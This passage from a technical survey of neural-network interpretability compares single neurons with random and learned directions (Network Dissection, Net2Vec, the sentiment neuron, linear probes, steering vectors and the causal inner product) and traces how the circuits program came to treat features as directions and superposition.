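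Suppose a layer has two neurons, and three pictures produce the activations (7, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 6). The first picture ranks highest on the first neuron, and the third ranks highest on the second neuron. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the projections are 5, 7 and 5.4, so the second picture ranks highest.

Szegedy and colleagues compared single neurons with random directions in a network for the handwritten digits of MNIST and in AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs, using pictures that the networks had not trained on. The pictures that most strongly activated a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those that most strongly activated a neuron. For example, the top digits were almost all 2s for both one neuron and one random direction. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning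 lies in the space as a whole. They compared this with Mikolov's word vectors, whose directions encode relations although single coordinates are unlikely to mean anything. They made this comparison in the same year that the word analogies appeared.

The evidence consists of a few rows of pictures. For MNIST, the paper shows four neurons and four random directions, with captions by the researchers. Some captions, such as "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke" for one of the neurons, would fit many digits. People readily find something in common among ten pictures, and without a score readers cannot tell whether neurons do better than random directions, or by how much. Pictures of the same digit also tend to have similar activations in the later layers of a trained network, so the most extreme pictures along almost any direction probably show one or two digits. Szegedy and colleagues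 acknowledge that the top pictures also do not explain how a layer responds to the rest of its inputs.

### Counting detectors before and after a rotation

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced judgement by eye with a score. Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, a collection of pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. People or programs had marked most of these concepts pixel by pixel. Bau and colleagues studied convolutional layers and treated each feature map as one unit.

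For each unit, they found the value that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the collection. They then enlarged the unit's map to the size of the picture and marked the regions above this value. The score for a unit and a concept is the intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels in both the unit's regions and the concept's regions) / (pixels in either),

with each count summed over the pictures. If a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and 500 pixels belong to both, the IoU is 500 / 2,000 = 0.25.

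Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its IoU with some concept is above 0.04, and they label it with its highest-scoring concept. This is a low bar, because if the unit's regions and the concept's regions have the same area, an overlap of just under 8% of that area is enough. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. They score a layer by its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that have at least one detector.

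"Network Dissection" (Bau et al., 2017) checked its automatic labels for units with human raters, using only units that people had found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the descriptions that people had written. In the first layer they accepted 82% of the human descriptions but only 37% of the automatic labels, partly because Broden, the image dataset that supplied the labels, has few names for simple patterns.

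The score made it possible to repeat Szegedy's comparison quantitatively. If most directions in a layer are interpretable, rotating the axes should change which concepts have detectors but not how many do. If training lines up concepts with the units, a rotation should reduce the number. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, so that each new unit was a random mix of the old ones. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Among partial rotations, larger ones reduced the number more.

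The rotation removes no information. Suppose the original network computes g(f(x)), where f is the part up to the rotated layer, and the rotated activation is r = Q f(x). Then g(Qᵀ r) gives exactly the same output because Qᵀ undoes Q, so accuracy cannot change. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues also showed that a network can learn from the rotated activations. They reset the final layers of an AlexNet and retrained them on the activations with and without a rotation. Accuracy, initially 50.3%, reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on two versions of AlexNet, one trained on places and one on objects, and the number of detectors fell in both.

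This is much stronger evidence than the rows of pictures. Both sets of axes carry the same information and are scored on the same labelled regions, and the difference is large. It supports studying neurons, because if the network treated all directions alike, we would not expect so many concepts to line up with its own axes. The extended study also shows that a unit's top pictures can be misleading. The top pictures for one rotated unit that best matched "head" looked highly consistent, but the unit's IoU over the whole collection was lower than that of the best original unit.

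The rotation test compares neurons with random mixes of 256 units, which are a weak baseline, so it doesn't show that a neuron is the best direction for a concept. Bau and colleagues wrote that they expected concepts to often align with combinations of several units, and that they measured single units to see how far the network had separated the concepts. Their count also depends on Broden's vocabulary, because a unit that detects something Broden doesn't label scores poorly.

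The alignment varied with training too. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors, although the network was slightly more accurate with it (50.5% against 50.0%). Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily. Tripling the number of units in the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet added many detectors while accuracy stayed about the same.

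### Learned combinations of filters

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared single neurons with a stronger alternative. For each concept in Broden, they learned one weight per filter, where a filter is the set of weights that produces one feature map. The resulting vector, which they call a concept embedding, is a concept direction learned from labels, as Kim's concept activation vectors are.

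They tested the vectors on two tasks. In segmentation, the aim is to mark the concept's pixels, and the prediction at each location is

σ(Σ wₖ · 1[Aₖ > Tₖ]),

where Aₖ is the value of filter k's map there, Tₖ is the threshold from Network Dissection, the bracket is 1 if the value exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. In classification, the aim is to decide whether the concept appears anywhere in the picture, and the weights apply to each map's average. Fong and Vedaldi compared each learned combination with the best single filter for the concept, choosing that filter on the training pictures and scoring both on others. The table shows the percentage of concepts for which the learned combination did at least as well, in the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on objects.

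| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6 | 87.8 |
| 2 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| 3 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| 4 | 82.3 | 87.9 |
| 5 | 75.7 | 88.1 |

A single filter is a special case of a combination, with one weight of 1 and the rest 0, so a combination should lose to a single filter only when training goes wrong. Consistent with this, 103 of the 133 concepts for which combinations lost at classification in the fifth layer had at most 20 positive training pictures, too few to fit 256 weights. In segmentation, combinations lost mostly on concepts with few examples or very small objects. The falling percentages for segmentation are therefore not good evidence that later layers represent more concepts with single filters.

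For some colours, combinations of filters were up to four times as good as the best single filter. Combinations helped even more in networks trained without human labels, for example to predict sounds. The average improvement in those networks was five to six times, compared with two to four times in networks trained with labels.

Most concepts needed more than one filter, but not all of them. Fong and Vedaldi kept only the filters with the largest weights, retrained the weights, and found the point where performance stopped improving. In the fifth layer, segmentation performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification needed about 15 filters for scenes and up to 50 for most other categories. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) later used a 16-filter version of Net2Vec as a baseline, alongside the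 full version and Network Dissection.

The best filter for one concept is often useful for others too. One filter in the fifth layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, about 15% of the filters were the best choice for at least 20 concepts in segmentation and 30 in classification. Some sharing is unavoidable because there are many more concepts than filters, but many filters were not the best choice for any concept.

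Fong and Vedaldi also criticise the habit of showing only the top pictures. For many pictures of a dog or a train, the best single filter had an IoU of zero, often because its value never passed the threshold. When they sorted the remaining pictures by IoU and took one from each tenth, the learned combination gave sensible outlines of dogs and airplanes across almost the whole range, while the single filter did so only for the highest-scoring pictures.

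They then treated the weight vectors like word vectors, citing Mikolov's work. The vector for "grass" minus "green" plus "blue" was closest to "sky", though with a cosine of only 0.17. The ranking probably excluded the three starting concepts, as the word test does, since none of them appears among the listed answers.

### The sentiment neuron

A labelled direction can also line up almost exactly with a single neuron. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 neurons in its state to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon reviews, without using sentiment labels. They then froze the model, took its final state after each labelled review as the activation, and trained a linear probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

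The probe minimised its error plus an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. For weight vectors of length one, this sum is 1 for (1, 0) and 1.4 for (0.6, 0.8), so the penalty favours directions near an axis. It also sets many weights to exactly zero. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), a post about the work, reports that the probe used surprisingly few neurons, which led the researchers to a single neuron that tracks sentiment.

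A threshold on this neuron alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 neurons. The penalty may have helped the researchers find the neuron, but it cannot explain how well the neuron works alone. Radford and colleagues also showed that the neuron influences the model's output. When they set it to 1 or −1 at every step while the model wrote reviews, the reviews became positive or negative to match, although the negative ones sometimes contained positive sentences.

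Radford and colleagues inferred that almost all the model's information about sentiment is in this one neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by training probes on the same model with the neuron, without it, and on the neuron alone. The table gives their accuracy in per cent on four sets of reviews.

| Reviews | All neurons | Sentiment neuron deleted | Sentiment neuron only |
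|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Deleting the sentiment neuron barely reduced the probe's accuracy, so the other neurons carry most of the same information, much as gender information survived the removal of one direction from word vectors. Keeping only that neuron reduced accuracy by about 3 percentage points on three of the sets. The drop was by far the smallest on IMDB, the set Radford and colleagues had used for their comparison. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 probes on random groups of 100 neurons on the Stanford set, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron. This shows that sentiment is spread widely, but each probe had 100 weights to fit, so the comparison doesn't establish that the neuron is ordinary.

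The probes on the final state also depended heavily on the end of the text. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every test review in the Stanford set, the probe on all neurons fell from 91.76% to 52.17% accuracy. A probe on the average state over the whole review still scored 89.13%.

Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the language model and found a similar neuron with the opposite sign, as Nvidia had in its own reproduction. This is evidence that the LSTM's axes are special, since otherwise we would expect each training run to put sentiment along a different mixture of neurons. Radford and colleagues suggest that the axes are special because the gates controlling an LSTM's memory multiply each neuron separately.

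### What happens when a neuron is removed

A neuron that responds clearly to one thing might still matter little to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, use "single direction" for either one unit or a linear combination of units. They measured how selective each unit is for a class by

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

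where μ_max is the unit's average value for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They then fixed one unit at a time to zero and measured the damage. In networks trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10), selectivity and damage had a correlation of −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In a network for MNIST digits, the correlation was only 0.095.

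Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that removing a single unit can sharply lower accuracy on particular classes while barely changing the average over all classes. Removing a unit for beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of places lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class changes the average by only 0.06 points. More than half of the units in the same layer caused a drop of over 10% on at least one class when removed. Removing the ten most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40%, whereas removing random units made a negligible difference.

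The units thus matter for particular classes, but a network trained without selective units might have done equally well. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts how Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding a term to the training objective that discourages class selectivity. Their networks did not need to learn selectivity, and in some cases learning it made them worse. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), they also point out that removing one unit can be misleading when others carry the same information, which is clearly the case for the sentiment neuron.

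### Special axes without one concept per axis

Bau and colleagues compared single neurons with random directions, while Fong and Vedaldi compared them with directions fitted to the concept. A neuron can match a concept better than random directions do but worse than a fitted direction does. Suppose a layer has 256 neurons, and a concept's direction has a weight of 0.5 on four of them and zero on the rest. Each of those four neurons has a cosine of 0.5 with the concept's direction. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.06 with it, and even the closest of 256 random directions would reach only about 0.18. A fitted combination of neurons can reach 1.

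If one of the four weights were 0.95 and the others small, the best neuron would be nearly as good as the combination, and a probe with an L1 penalty would rely mainly on that neuron. Sentiment in the LSTM is closer to this case, though other neurons carry copies of the information. Fong and Vedaldi found intermediate cases in AlexNet. For 82% of the concepts in its fifth layer, the filters that did well alone also tended to have large weights in the combination.

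The non-linear function probably makes the axes special, giving the layer what Elhage and colleagues later called a privileged basis. A concept on its own axis can pass through ReLU without interference from other concepts. When a concept is spread over several neurons, whatever else those neurons represent also affects whether ReLU sets each one to zero. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed out that single coordinates of word vectors are unlikely to have meaning because the vectors can be rotated freely, but this argument does not apply to a layer with ReLU.

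Even a privileged axis need not represent a single concept. The networks with batch normalisation kept their non-linear functions but had far fewer detectors. The layer also matters. Bau and colleagues rotated a convolutional layer, whereas *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that neurons in the fully connected layers near AlexNet's output tend to respond to various concepts, such as a mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub. If Szegedy and colleagues used such a layer to choose their photographs, its neurons may have been hardly easier to interpret than random directions.

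The non-linearity also complicates the use of directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling up an activation can switch neurons in later layers on or off, which may change the direction of the activations there, whereas in a linear network it would change only their length.

*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes a set of directions that an unsupervised method learned from the activations of one layer of a language model. A statistical test showed that the layer's neurons were a privileged basis, but only 4% of the directions could be explained well by a single neuron, and another 4% by two to ten neurons. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons.

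## How the methods compare

The supervised methods differ in what a person has to supply, how researchers compute the vector, and what they compare the result with.

| Method | What a person supplies | Where the vector lives | How researchers compute it | Use | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word analogy | One or more word pairs with the same relation | Word embedding | Subtract one word's vector from the other's | Find the missing word | None at first; later, baselines that ignore the offset, and shuffled pairs |
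| Gender direction | Ten word pairs | Word embedding | First principal component of the centred pairs | Score words and remove gender from them | Random vectors; crowd ratings |
| Linear probe | Inputs with labels | A hidden layer | Weights of a linear classifier | Measure how readable a property is | Untrained networks; random labels |
| Iterative nullspace projection | Vectors with labels | Word embedding or hidden layer | Weights of one classifier after another | Remove a property | The same number of random directions |
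| Concept activation vector (CAV) | Pictures of the concept and random pictures | A layer of an image classifier | Classifier weights, scaled to length one | Measure a class's sensitivity to the concept | Many runs with new random pictures |
| Net2Vec | Pictures with the concept's pixels marked | A layer of an image classifier | Learned weights, one per filter | Mark or detect the concept | The best single filter |

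The two word methods rely on differences between vectors, while the other four rely on trained weights. These approaches can give quite different directions for the same examples. Random labels are the control for probes, and new random pictures are the control for CAVs, but neither control tests whether the vector suits its use.

### Classifier weights and mean differences

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Inputs with a certain concept have the average activation (1, 0), and inputs without it have the average (−1, 0). The mean difference is δ = (2, 0), so on average the concept changes only the first neuron. Within each group, both neurons have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8:

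Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

If the noise is normally distributed, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. The inverse of Σ is [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]] divided by 0.36, so the weights are proportional to w = (1, −0.8), which is about 39 degrees from the mean difference.

The classifier gives weight to the second neuron because that neuron carries much of the same noise as the first. For example, an input without the concept might have activation (0.5, 1.2). The first neuron is positive, which on its own would suggest that the concept is present, but the second is also high, so noise has probably raised both. The classifier's score is 0.5 − 0.8 × 1.2 = −0.46, which correctly indicates that the concept is absent. Reading along w instead of using the first neuron alone keeps the difference between the two groups' average scores at 2 but cuts the variance of the noise from 1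 to 0.36. If both groups are equally common, accuracy rises from 84% to 95%.

The mean difference is the better choice for adding the concept to an activation. Adding (2, 0) to the activation of an input without the concept changes it as the concept does on average. Raising the classifier's score by the same amount along w would require adding about (1.22, −0.98). This gives the first neuron only 61% of its usual change and lowers the second by almost 1, although the concept has no average effect on the second neuron. Later layers that use the second neuron would then respond to a change unrelated to the concept.

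The same problem affects the TCAV score. Suppose the output for a class rises by 1 for each unit of the second neuron and does not depend on the first. The directional derivative along w, scaled to length one, is −0.62, so the class appears to depend negatively on the concept. The derivative along the mean difference is 0.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues described this problem in neuroimaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). They warned against reading a classifier's weights as a map of where the brain processes something. A surgeon who relied on such a map could cut the wrong tissue. A brain–computer interface can use the weights as they are, because it only has to decode the brain's state accurately. Haufe and colleagues use "filter" for the weights that extract a signal and "activation pattern" for the vector that describes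 how strongly the signal appears in each measurement channel.

In the simplest example, one channel records the signal plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and another records only the disturbance. The best filter, (1, −1), removes the disturbance by subtracting the second channel from the first, so both channels get equally large weights although the second contains none of the signal. In another example, the filter gives the channel without the signal twice as much weight as the informative one. The filter's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the correct label, compared with 0.83 for the informative channel alone and 0.04 for the other.

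Haufe and colleagues also prove that each set of filters has a unique corresponding set of patterns. For a single filter w, the formula is

pattern = Σₓ w / variance of the score,

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of all the data, including the difference between the groups. In the two-neuron example, with equally large groups, Σₓ = [[2, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], so Σₓ w = (1.36, 0). The score's variance is also 1.36, which gives the pattern (1, 0). Raising the score by 2 therefore means adding (2, 0), the mean difference.

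The formula was tested on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10% of each measurement and a distractor 60%. The patterns it produced had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern. The filters' correlations with the true pattern were only 0.44 without regularisation, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty, and varied much more between datasets.

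Regularisation brought the filters closer to the pattern but did not solve the problem. Haufe and colleagues add that a sparse filter can extract a signal that appears in many channels. The sentiment neuron, which researchers found with the help of an L1 penalty, may be an example.

The pattern is only as good as the filter's extraction of the signal, and if two brain processes tend to occur together, it includes channels that belong to either. The mean difference for a visual concept likewise includes whatever tends to accompany that concept in the example pictures. Still, the mean difference seems to be a better vector to add than the probe weights. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) cites an experiment on making a language model more truthful in which probe weights worked significantly worse than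 differences between activations.

### Word pairs, probes and steering

A vector that suits reading and one that suits adding can both be called "the direction of a concept". Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three meanings of the claim that a model represents a concept linearly:

- Subspace: the offsets of all word pairs that differ in the concept, such as king–queen and man–woman, lie along one line.
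- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept's value.
- Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

Word analogies and the gender direction use the subspace notion, probes use measurement, and steering uses intervention. *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (Freenor and Alvarez, 2025) groups CAVs with the probes. Analysts do obtain CAVs by probing, but a TCAV score describes the effect of a step along the CAV, which is closer to intervention.

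Park and colleagues connect the three notions at the last step of a language model. There, as in Jiang and colleagues' theory, the text vector f(x) and the output vectors g(y) determine the probabilities of the next word. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, and call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The choice between English and French is not separable from the choice between English and Russian.

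Suppose all the offsets for gender, such as g(queen) − g(king), are positive multiples of one vector u. Then

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = f(x) · (g(queen) − g(king)) = α f(x) · u,

where the positive number α depends on the word pair but u does not. The vector from the word pairs is thus also a linear probe for gender. Park and colleagues argue that it is cleaner than a trained one. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a trained probe could mix language into its reading of gender, but u would not.

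Steering uses a second vector, v. If two texts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," differ only in their odds for gender, v is the direction from the first text's vector to the second's. Park and colleagues prove that v has a positive dot product with u and a dot product of zero with the corresponding vector of every separable concept. Adding a positive multiple of v to f(x) therefore raises the odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves the odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged.

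A concept's u and its steering vector can point in different directions. Suppose u is (1, −0.8) for gender and (0, 1) for French. The steering vector for gender must be perpendicular to (0, 1), so it is (1, 0). Adding (1, −0.8) instead would also make French less likely. In the earlier example, (1, −0.8) was the direction of the classifier weights and (1, 0) was the direction of the mean difference.

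### The causal inner product

In the example, the ordinary dot product of the two reading vectors is −0.8, but the model's predictions don't determine this number. As with word embeddings, an invertible change of coordinates can change the angles between the vectors while leaving every prediction the same. The −0.8 therefore doesn't by itself show that gender and French are related. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) accordingly argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same.

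Park and colleagues therefore replace the dot product with a causal inner product, aᵀMb, where the matrix M must make the reading vectors of separable concepts perpendicular. In the example, M = [[1.64, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] does this. Multiplying the reading vectors by M gives the steering vectors, (1, 0) for gender and (0.8, 1) for French.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" proves that if a causal inner product exists, and there are enough separable concepts for their reading vectors to span the space, then the inner product turns each concept's reading vector into its steering vector. A set of word pairs is then enough to obtain both vectors. The proof assumes that the offsets between a concept's word pairs are parallel, so it does not show that any concept has a shared direction.

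Finding M directly would require the reading vectors of a very large number of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is little help in predicting its value on a separable one. This assumption narrows the choice of M but leaves more than one candidate. They choose the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors and acknowledge that they have no principle for preferring it to the others. The result resembles the classifier's formula, Σ⁻¹δ, but the covariance is computed over the words of the vocabulary instead of a layer's activations, and multiplying by its inverse turns a reading vector into a steering vector instead of the reverse.

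Park and colleagues tested their theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, most of them from the Bigger Analogy Test Set. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs, and they averaged the pairs' offsets to get its direction. They compared each pair's offset with the average of the others, which avoids the inflated agreement that Fournier and colleagues had warned about. For 26 concepts, the pairs agreed with the average substantially better than random pairs of words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

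The direction from French to Spanish also separated French from Spanish passages of Wikipedia, while the gender direction did not. Adding the steering vector for gender changed the most probable next word after "Long live the" from "king" to "queen". It also made "woman" the most probable next word after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a".

The steering results show that the output vectors are arranged as the theory requires, but not that the model's earlier layers use the direction. The steering step comes after the model's last layer, so a step of size c along v always changes the log odds of "queen" over "king" by c v · (g(queen) − g(king)), whatever the text. The 15 texts in the experiment are therefore not 15 separate tests of that change.

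The method also works only for concepts that a pair of single tokens can express. Nguyen and Leng point out that no such pair expresses truthfulness, and that "king" and "queen" differ in more than gender, since they are also neighbouring playing cards and begin with different letters. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal.

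### Only the last layer

The proof applies only to the vectors just before the output. A vector added in an earlier layer passes through further non-linear steps, so its effect on the log odds is not a fixed dot product. Park and colleagues say that they do not address intermediate layers, where Alain and Bengio trained their probes and Kim and colleagues computed CAVs.

In language models, too, much of the evidence for linear structure comes from the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite work on a 28-layer model in which probes and steering worked best at the fifteenth layer, and several other studies with similar results. They note that most known examples of non-linear representation, such as numbers arranged in a spiral, come from last layers. It is an open problem why linear structure should be clearer in the middle layers, where the theorems do not apply.

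### Random vectors are nearly perpendicular too

Park and colleagues also report that most pairs of their 27 concepts are nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, as the theory predicts for separable concepts. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that this is trivially true in high-dimensional spaces, and they obtained similar results from random data.

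The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√d. LLaMA-2's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so the cosine between two random ones is typically about 0.016 in size. The proof in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* uses random matrices, whose columns are nearly perpendicular for the same reason, to show that the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons. A cosine near zero between two concept vectors may therefore mean that the concepts are separable, or only that the vectors are unrelated.

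Comparing the causal product with the ordinary dot product does not remove this doubt. In LLaMA-2, the ordinary product already made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular, and the causal product did clearly better. In Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google, only the causal product made them nearly perpendicular. But the causal product multiplies by the inverse covariance, which whitens the vectors, and Lee and colleagues cite evidence that whitening can make random vectors nearly perpendicular even when the concepts are not separable.

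Park and colleagues also found groups of related concepts whose directions were not perpendicular, such as the ten about verbs and the four about languages. Some of this pattern could arise even if the output vectors were random, because the concepts share words. For example, the offsets from "accept" to "accepts" and from "accept" to "accepted" both subtract the vector for "accept". If a, b and c are unrelated vectors of equal length, the offsets b − a and c − a still have a cosine of about 0.5.

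The objection is weaker against the other experiments. Unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions are almost never strongly aligned, so the agreement among word pairs is unlikely to be chance, and a random direction would not reliably tell French from Spanish. The objection also does not undermine the bilingual results in *When Language Representations Interact*, which reports stable linear representations for 28 pairs of languages in three models. However, the paper's finding that these representations are largely separable under a causal inner product is harder to interpret without a comparison with random vectors.

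## Features as directions in the circuits program

With the supervised methods, a person chooses a concept and then looks for its direction. Researchers in the circuits program instead assumed that a network is built from directions and tried to find out what each one responds to. Four publications from 2018 to 2022, all co-authored by Chris Olah, show how this view developed. Their citations and acknowledgements also show where the program had contact with the supervised work.

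### Meaningful directions in 2018

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues built interactive displays of the hidden layers of GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), two years before the circuits program began. They paired each neuron with a generated picture of what excites it, so a viewer sees, for example, a floppy ear instead of an index number. They introduced the method for neurons but added that it works with "any basis of activations".

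The article uses "feature" loosely, without defining it, for something that a network detects. As evidence that directions in networks are meaningful, it cites earlier research and gives the king and queen arithmetic with word vectors as a striking example. Its references are listed in citation order, and the entries around this point are *Network Dissection*, Szegedy's comparison of neurons with random directions, a word2vec paper by Mikolov, and Radford, Metz and Chintala's work on image generators.

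The article estimates how much each channel contributes to the output by multiplying the channel's activation by the gradient, and notes that Kim and colleagues do something similar for learned combinations of channels with concept activation vectors. Looking at single channels and looking at combinations can give different impressions of the same layer. In the earlier example with the activation (3, 4), the directional derivative is zero because the two neurons' contributions, 12 and −12, cancel.

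The acknowledgements show that Kim's and Olah's groups were in contact and knew each other's work. Kim and colleagues thank Olah and two others for the code behind their generated pictures, and "Christopher", evidently Olah, for sharing early work on attribution to "semantically meaningful channels". Justin Gilmer, one of Kim's co-authors, was acting editor of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Another co-author, Martin Wattenberg, gave feedback on the article, and Guillaume Alain, who had proposed linear probes, reviewed it. These records don't show that Olah got the idea of features as directions from Kim or Alain, and he had already written about meaningful directions in *Feature Visualization*.

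### The definition in "Zoom In"

In a March 2020 essay, Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks, the first of which was: "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions." The essay's glossary defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", meaning a single number computed from each input, and adds that the features in the essay are directions "and often simply individual neurons".

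Under this definition, a feature need not match any human idea. In the glossary, a "meaningful feature" is one that responds to a property people can describe, such as a curve. Olah and colleagues claim, based on thousands of hours spent studying neurons, that the typical feature is meaningful. Researchers have to discover what a feature in the circuits sense means, whereas the meaning of a concept activation vector is known from the start, because the analyst chose the pictures, and the open question is whether the network uses it.

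Olah and colleagues call their claims speculative. They model them on three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong. They acknowledge that others had suggested something like the first claim. For intuition about directions, the glossary refers readers to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and an article on activation atlases, written by overlapping groups of authors.

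The reference list of the program's founding essay includes a word2vec paper, the sentiment neuron paper, *Network Dissection*, and two critical studies, one by Donnelly and Roegiest and one by Morcos and colleagues. It omits Kim's paper on concept activation vectors, Alain and Bengio's on probes, and Szegedy's on random directions. Olah knew Kim's and Szegedy's papers, because his 2018 article had cited them. An introductory essay need not cite everything its authors have read, but without these citations the essay contains no evidence of a debt to probes or concept activation vectors.

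### Why image circuits used neurons

A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. The features can be directions as well as neurons, since the weight from a direction u in one layer to a direction v in the next is u W vᵀ, where W is the matrix of weights between the layers. For example, if two neurons connect to a later neuron with weights of 1 and 0.5, the direction (0.6, 0.8) connects to it with a weight of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.

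In practice, Olah and colleagues worked mostly with single neurons, which is convenient in InceptionV1. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and applies ReLU to it, so its incoming weights and a constant determine its value for a given input. For a direction that mixes neurons, the combined incoming weights and constants aren't enough, because ReLU is applied to each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have weighted sums of 2 and −1, the value along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.4 before ReLU and 1.2 after it, because ReLU changes the −1 to 0 and leaves the 2 unchanged.

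The choice of network also helped. Olah and his co-authors had used GoogLeNet in 2018 because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", for reasons they were still investigating. The approach may therefore work less well on other networks.

Olah and colleagues' best-documented example is a family of neurons that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. They give seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. Pictures generated to excite the neurons show curves, and so do the photographs that excite them most. The neurons respond to drawn curves but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. As a picture is rotated, one neuron gradually stops responding and the next in the family starts. The incoming weights detect smaller curves arranged along the larger one, and later neurons use the outputs to detect circles and spirals.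 The researchers also set all the weights by hand according to their explanation, and the result closely imitated the original neurons.

This evidence is broader than a probe's accuracy or a TCAV score because it covers what the neurons respond to, how the network computes them and what it uses them for. However, gathering it takes a lot of work for each feature, and someone first has to know which neuron or direction to examine.

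### Superposition and the search without labels

Neurons with several unrelated meanings, such as the one that responds to cat faces and car fronts, are a particular problem for studying circuits. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that can't be considered separately.

Olah and colleagues also found a case that suggests how such neurons arise. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron, and the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They call this superposition and think it saves neurons for other tasks.

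For example, suppose two neurons have the values (1, 0) for one kind of dog, (0, 1) for another and (0.8, 0.8) for a car. A later neuron that computes ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1.2) gives 0.4 for the car and 0 for either dog, while ReLU(n₁ − n₂) responds only to the first dog and ReLU(n₂ − n₁) only to the second. Two neurons can thus represent three features, as long as only one is present at a time. If both dogs appear together, the values are (1, 1), and only the later neuron for cars responds. This encoding therefore depends on features that rarely occur together, as Olah and colleagues also say of cars and dogs.

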